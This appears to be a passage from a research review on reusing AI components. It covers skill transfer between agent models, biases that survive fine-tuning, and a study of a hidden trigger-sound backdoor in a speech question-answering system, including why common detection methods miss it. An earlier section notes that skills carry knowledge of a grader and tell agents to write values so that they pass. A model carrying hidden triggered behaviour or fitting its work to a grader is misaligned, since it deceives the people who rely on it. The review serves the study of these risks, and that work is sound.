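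The spreadsheet skills transferred well between programs, probably in part because they contain knowledge of the test. The grader reads the values stored in cells, so an agent that writes a formula can fail if nothing has calculated the result. One rule in the skills is therefore to write calculated values, even when the request mentions formulas. This rule works in either program because the grader is the same, but it would be worse for someone who wanted a spreadsheet that updates itself.

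Skills are harder to transfer to a different test. A skill refined on the OlympiadBench mathematics problems raised scores on another set, Omni-MATH, by 3.7 points for GPT-5.4, 1.8 for the mini version and 1.3 for nano. Without margins of error, these gains are weak evidence that the skill's text conveys a general way of doing mathematics.

### Skills from weaker and stronger models

In *SKILLMENTOR*, Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026) refined skills with eight small models and tested each model's collection on all eight. A separate mentor model invents tasks, looks for those on which the working model does much worse than a strong reference model, and writes a corrective skill. The skill is added to the collection only if it greatly improves the working model's next attempt. The table gives percentage scores for skills moved between models in the Qwen3.5 family, with model sizes in billions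 of weights. AppWorld consists of long tasks in simulated apps, and BFCLv3 tests whether models call software functions correctly.

| Source → recipient | AppWorld: no skill | Transferred | Own | BFCLv3: no skill | Transferred | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 → 9 | 30.0 | 41.3 | 41.0 | 47.8 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| 4 → 9 | 30.0 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 47.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 9 → 4 | 24.4 | 31.3 | 35.1 | 40.2 | 48.3 | 59.6 |
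| 9 → 0.6 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 28.5 | 41.0 |

The largest model did about as well with the smallest model's skills as with its own, while the smallest model gained little from the largest model's skills. Bao and colleagues think this is because weaker models fail in more ways, so their skill collections cover more. On AppWorld, the 4-billion-weight model ended with 42 skills and the 9-billion-weight model with 29, and the extra skills mostly concerned the details of calling functions. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether 29 skills drawn at random from the larger collection would do as well.

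In a control test, the 9-billion-weight model used skills from a mentor of the same size that had not been trained for the job, and scored 34.0 on AppWorld. Having some corrective advice in the right format therefore accounts for about 4 of the 11 points it gained from its own skills.

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) found a very different pattern on spreadsheets. Its method keeps a running file of past failures and rejected edits and uses it in later revisions. The scores are averages over three runs of the whole process.

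| Recipient | No skill | Own skill | Skill from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skill from Qwen-3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 21.1 (own) | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 33.6 | 25.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 81.7 | 40.6 | 81.7 (own) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 68.0 | 37.1 | 72.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 76.6 | 18.1 | 63.4 |

The weakest model's skill did not help the 27-billion-weight Qwen and made Gemma and Gemini perform much worse. Its instructions called for single-line Python commands, which helped the weakest model avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing a complete program. They also called for repeated checks that could use up Gemini's steps before it finished the task. The stronger Qwen's skill helped both smaller models more than their own skills did.

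On OfficeQA, the skill learned by the 4-billion-weight model lowered that model's score from 30.2 to 28.5 but raised the 27-billion-weight model's score from 42.1 to 52.9. The drop could be due to chance, but the rise is large. Tang and colleagues report that small models tend to lose track of detailed search instructions in long documents and go back to their usual way of reading. A model can therefore develop a good procedure without being able to follow it.

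These findings conflict with Bao and colleagues' claim that skills move better from weak models to strong ones. Part of the conflict may come from who writes the skills. In SkillMentor, one mentor model writes every skill, so a weak source model determines which mistakes the skills address but not how they are worded. In WikiSkill, the source model develops the skill and can build in its own workarounds. The systems also deliver skills differently. SkillMentor's agents look up the skills that match a task, while WikiSkill puts all of them in the prompt, where a bad instruction is harder to avoid. The largest recipient in the Qwen comparisons above had only nine billion weights, so those tests provide little evidence about models as capable as Gemini.

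The GPT results are closer to WikiSkill's. In the *SKILLADAM* comparison, GPT-5.4-mini scored 61.4 with Yang and colleagues' spreadsheet skill learned from GPT-5.5's practice runs, but only 47.5 with the skill learned from its own. GPT-5.5 was the optimiser for both skills, so the higher score probably came from better practice runs.

### One skill in two professions

The same model can also reuse a skill in a different job. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks for six professional roles. The tasks deliberately leave out details that a skill should supply. For example, the model might be told to extract the transaction table from a bank statement, but not which software library to use or what to do when the table runs over several pages.

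In one study, researchers made two versions of a skill for working with PDF files, refining one on project managers' tasks and the other on data scientists' tasks. Refinement raised scores by 11.7 points in the project manager's role and 6.2 in the data scientist's. When the researchers used each version in the other role, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

Belikova and colleagues attribute this to the two professions' different reasons for opening a PDF. Project managers want a summary for executives, and data scientists want data they can analyse. The text of a skill can include assumptions about the work even where it reads like general advice. For example, if practice on data tasks had added a rule to extract every row of every table, a data scientist would want that rule, but an agent that followed it for a project manager would obscure the main points with detail.

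Here the agent may do worse because it follows the instructions well, whereas the small model on OfficeQA failed because it could not keep to them. In Millikan's terms, the skill is outside its normal conditions, much as the alignment software was on Ariane 5. Each instruction can still produce the result the process selected it for, but that result no longer serves the user.

The evidence comes from one skill and two roles. Only a quarter of the tasks for each combination of role and skill were used for testing, so each score probably depends on a handful of tasks. The losses are presumably measured against the handwritten skill that refinement started from, as in the benchmark's other refinement tests. If so, an agent with the wrong profession's skill might still do better than one with no skill.

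Other results from the benchmark make overfitting to the practice tasks a credible explanation. One refinement method, EvoSkill, gained 14.9 points on the tasks it had practised but lost 2.7 on new ones. With more varied experience, another method, Hermes, went from losing 1.4 points on new tasks to gaining 18.0, although two of the five methods still gained nothing. Skills refined from several models' records also transferred better, scoring 73.1 per cent in one test, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 per cent for skills from a single model's records. In that test, skills from weaker single models did better than those from stronger ones, which agrees with Bao and colleagues.

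### General procedures and fitted wording

Some skills contain procedures that many models can use. On LiveMath, the skill from the 4-billion-weight Qwen raised Gemma's score from 33.9 to 73.1 and Gemini's from 33.0 to 67.5. Gemma reached only 56.7 with its own skill. But the same test also produced some of the weakest transfers in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so a skill's subject does not determine whether it will transfer. Transfer may depend on which rules a particular run found. Yang and colleagues' LiveMath skill for GPT-5.5 in ordinary chat came from a single accepted update, and another run could have produced a different skill.

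The single-line Python commands are the best example of instructions fitted to one model, but the problem there was a working method that suited the small model, and the exact wording may have mattered little. *SKILLADAM* suggests that its skills transfer well because they describe the task's procedures without relying on phrasing suited to the source model, but its experiments do not test this.

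Researchers could separate the two by asking a third model to rewrite a skill in different words while keeping every step, then giving both versions to the source model and the recipient. If the source model did worse with the rewritten version, its original gain depended partly on wording. A second rewrite could keep the overall procedure but remove instructions about particular commands. If Gemini's spreadsheet score recovered with that version, the small model's workarounds caused the drop and the rest of its procedure was sound. As a control, researchers could also test a skill of the same length from an unrelated task to measure how much any page of confident instructions changes the score.

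## Biases and hidden behaviour carried by a reused component

Reused weights can carry unwanted behaviour, as the small Qwen model's spreadsheet skill did, but engineers cannot find it by reading the weights. Some of it is ordinary bias from the donor's training data, and occasionally it is a hidden response that somebody added on purpose. Such behaviour may do no visible harm until conditions change, as with the leftover alignment routine on Ariane 5.

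### Biases that outlast fine-tuning

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) started with an image classifier that had learned to associate a small yellow square with dogs. They trained it further on other image datasets, none of which contained the square. They then added the square to test images and counted how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they repeated the experiment starting from a classifier that had never seen the square.

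When every layer except the last was frozen, the square caused more wrong answers than in the control on every dataset. Training all the layers reduced the effect but did not remove it. Network designs other than ResNet-18, the main one used, were less affected.

Their experiment with faces is closer to everyday bias. They trained a donor to tell old faces from young ones, using 5,000 men (4,000 of them old) and 5,000 women (4,000 of them young). They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces, split equally among old men, young men, old women and young women. Even when they fine-tuned every layer, the resulting model was more sensitive to gender than one whose donor had learned from balanced faces.

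Some biases appear without anyone deliberately arranging the data. Adding a yellow disc or a chain-link fence to a photograph pushes ImageNet models towards "tennis ball" or "chainlink fence". These additions still skewed the models' answers after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, but did not affect models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. This is good evidence that the bias came from the donor model.

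### What new examples can correct

Salman and colleagues explain why the bias persists with a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "dog" and a negative total means "cat". Gradient training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, so a weight whose input is always zero never changes.

Suppose the first input measures how dog-like the animal's shape is, from −1 to 1, and the second is 1 if there is a yellow square and 0 if not. The donor's weights are (1, 3). If the new images have no squares, training might change the first weight to 2, but it cannot change the second. The new model then gives a cat with a first input of −1 a score of −2, which is correct. Adding a yellow square raises the score to −2 + 3 = 1, so the model classifies the cat as a dog.

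If equal numbers of cats and dogs had squares, training would tend to shrink the second weight. Weight decay would also shrink it, but slowly. Salman and colleagues tried this remedy in real networks, adding squares evenly across the classes of the new data. It removed the bias when all layers could change, but not when only the last layer could. This is probably because the square alters frozen features that the last layer also needs for recognising objects, so reducing the weights on those features would make recognition worse.

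### A language model that learned the bias again

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model from Facebook, to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they changed the model's biases by adding noise to its word representations, applying a debiasing method to them, or replacing all the pretrained weights with random ones.

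These changes made little difference to the occupation classifier. At every strength of bias removal, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to identify surgeons correctly when their biographies used "he" as when they used "she". Even a classifier trained from random weights showed nearly the same pattern of bias across the 28 occupations, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.64 for toxic comments.

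In the ordinary pretrained model, biases before and after fine-tuning were moderately correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for comments. Steed and colleagues explain this correlation by stereotypes that appear in both the pretraining and fine-tuning text, rather than by transfer of bias from the pretrained model. Their statistical analysis linked most of the final bias to the fine-tuning data. But balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation hardly changed the result, so simple counts do not capture everything in the data that produces the bias.

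Pretraining did matter in one experiment. The researchers removed from the toxicity data every comment that used words such as "gay" to mention certain groups of people. The bias pattern of a model trained from random weights then had a correlation of only 0.09 with the original pattern, compared with 0.93 for the pretrained model. The linear example predicts this result, because fine-tuning can do little to correct what the donor learned about a word that never appears in the new data.

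The two sets of findings are compatible because what happens to a bias depends on which weights can change and what the new examples contain.

| In the new training data | Reused layers frozen | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is absent | The bias persists (yellow square) | It persists, sometimes more weakly (yellow square, removed words) |
| The cue is present but does not predict the label | It persists in part (yellow square) | It disappears (yellow square) or persists (gender and age) |
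| The cue predicts the label as it did for the donor | No test in these two studies | The model learns the bias even from random weights (occupations) |

### How much new data it takes

The amount of new data also matters. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, trained one donor to classify faces as men or women and others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the donors, with no frozen layers, to recognise 11 other features, using 1,024 photographs for each feature. The gender donor led to more gender bias than any other donor for four of these features, including blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven.

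The donor had the most influence when the new feature was strongly linked to gender in the data and harder to see than gender. For bags under the eyes, the difference between donors disappeared at about 4,096 photographs. Adjusting the mix of men and women in the fine-tuning set could also nearly halve the bias without lowering performance.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bias linking gender and age persisted even when every layer was trained on 10,000 balanced photographs. That donor had already learned to predict age using gender as a shortcut, so it may have needed little change to do well on the new photographs. How much bias persists also depends on the donor. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) reports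 that a model pretrained on a very large collection kept its gender associations, while a small ResNet-18 mostly took on those of the new data.

Prompting can adapt a model without changing its weights. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared gender biases in how four language models continued a text and in how they answered multiple-choice questions about the same sentences. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94 in every model. However, correlation does not measure the size of the biases. In the largest model, a 70-billion-weight Llama 3, asking the question directly reduced the average bias from 22.0 to 9.9 per cent.

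### Image encoders with different biases

When engineers join a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model, only the connector can learn to correct the encoder's biases. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built ten such systems with the same language model but different versions of CLIP. The versions were similar in accuracy but differed in bias. The researchers compared bias in the encoders with bias in the systems' captions and answers, using several measures of each. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant.

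The lack of a significant correlation is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. With ten systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest was 0.61. Correlations also can't reveal a bias that all ten encoders share. If every version of CLIP had the same stereotype and every system reproduced it in full, the correlation would be zero.

Ramos and colleagues think the encoders' differences fade because each connector learns to produce inputs that the same language model can use. On their measure, the average similarity between encoders was 0.940 before the connectors and 0.994 after them. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not report the figure for untrained connectors, which might also make the outputs look more alike. A high average similarity also does not rule out small differences that affect how a system describes women or people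 with darker skin.

When an encoder is reused without further training, its biases seem to have a more direct effect. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that biases in CLIP-type models carry over when the models are used to search for images by text or text by image. Encoders can also carry unwanted properties that don't involve social groups. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that encoders for images of tissue samples tend to group the images by hospital. When the researchers classified a sample by its most similar neighbours, the misleading neighbours came disproportionately from the same hospital as the sample.

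### A speech system with one compromised part

Deliberately hidden behaviour is easier to trace than ordinary bias, because researchers know which response to look for. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) followed such a response through a system that answers questions about recorded speech. Like systems that answer questions about images, it has an encoder followed by a connector and a language model, but its encoder processes audio.

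The researchers began with systems that had learned to give a fixed answer whenever a recording contained a certain sound. One system answered that the speaker was angry, and another gave a set sentence in place of the transcription. The researchers then took one part from a compromised system, froze it, and trained the other two parts on clean data. The table gives percentages.

| Compromised part | "Angry" when the sound is present | Set sentence when the sound is present | Emotion accuracy on ordinary recordings |
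|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | Not reported | 61.2 |
| Whole system | 93.7 | 99.2 | 64.2 |
| Encoder only | 63.5 | 0 | 67.4 |
| Connector only | 19.1 | 0 | 69.2 |
| Language model only | 17.2 | 0 | 53.1 |

The encoder carried the emotion response into the new system, which still did well on ordinary recordings. An engineer who tested only the system's accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the response was there.

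### Whether 19.1 and 17.2 per cent are more than chance

The recordings express six emotions, so a system that guessed evenly would answer "angry" 16.7 per cent of the time. The researchers tested on roughly 740 of the 7,442 recordings, those of about a tenth of the actors, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The language model's 17.2 per cent is well within the margin of error, and the connector's 19.1 per cent is less than two standard errors above even guessing.

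However, guessing may be the wrong comparison, because these systems recognise most emotions correctly. The system with the compromised connector misidentifies 30.8 per cent of ordinary recordings. If its errors were spread evenly over the five wrong emotions, it would label other emotions "angry" only about 6 per cent of the time, and the system with the compromised language model would do so about 9 per cent of the time. Fortier and colleagues define their measure as the share of inputs "flipped" to the chosen answer, which suggests that they exclude recordings of real anger. If so, both rates could include a remnant of the hidden response.

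The two low rates could also arise without any hidden response. Errors are rarely spread evenly across the possible answers, and a sudden noise might make any system more likely to answer "angry". Fortier and colleagues report how accurate a system with no compromised parts is on ordinary recordings, but not how often it answers "angry" when the sound is present, which is the control needed here. They treat both low rates as failures of the hidden response, and they may be right, but their figures are not enough to confirm it. The encoder's 63.5 per cent is far above any of these baselines.

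For transcription, accidental matches are not a problem, since no clean system would produce the target sentence by chance. But the measure counts only exact matches, so a score of 0 per cent does not rule out smaller errors.

### Why the part and the task both matter

Only the encoder receives the recording itself. The sound hardly changes the activations of a clean encoder, but it noticeably shifts those of a compromised one. The compromised connector and language model had learned their response alongside a compromised encoder. When the researchers put either of them behind a newly trained clean encoder, the shift they had learned to respond to was probably missing. In Millikan's terms, they were outside their normal conditions. Their weights had not changed, so the low rates don't show that these two parts had become harmless. The rates also don't show that reused connectors are safe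 in general, because in other experiments a connector learned the response while the encoder stayed clean.

To see why the task matters, the researchers compared activations for the same recordings with and without the sound, where a similarity of 1 means no difference. In the transcription experiment, the similarity was only 0.62 after the compromised encoder but almost 1 after the newly trained connector. The same happened when the fixed answer concerned the speaker's gender or age, and the hidden response failed there too. For emotion, the similarity after the connector was 0.93, so part of the difference remained.

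Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training erases the response when the fixed answer plainly contradicts the recording. A recording has one correct transcription, but the same voice could pass for frightened or angry. The clean data presumably never pair the sound with a correct answer, though, so the explanation needs another step. Plausibly, the new connector learns to pass on whatever helps with ordinary speech. A small shift in the encoder's output then changes little when the evidence is strong, as it is for a speaker's gender, but can decide the answer when the evidence is weak, as the accuracy figures show it is for emotion. The researchers could test this by comparing recordings of obvious and ambiguous emotions. If the explanation is right, the sound should change the answer much less often for the obvious ones.

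### What retraining leaves in the part

In the transcription experiment, the new connector stopped the hidden response from reaching the output, but the frozen encoder still reacted to the sound exactly as before. If another engineer reused the encoder with a different connector trained for a different task, the response might affect the output again.

Training the encoder as well could remove the hidden response. Salman and colleagues removed the yellow-square bias by training every layer on images with squares in all classes, but they knew which cue to include. Engineers can likewise collect balanced examples to correct a known bias, such as one about gender. They usually don't know the cue for a hidden response, and ordinary examples may never activate the weights that need correcting.

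The response is also hard to find in the activations. One standard method sorts the activations for a single answer into two groups, on the assumption that the tampered examples will form one of them. In the speech encoders, the two groups mostly reflected the speaker's gender. Sorting into four groups did isolate the tampered examples, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, already knowing which examples had been tampered with.

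Models merged by adding weight changes can inherit hidden behaviour from a single contributor. Researchers are developing defences, including Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *From Parameters to Feature Space*.
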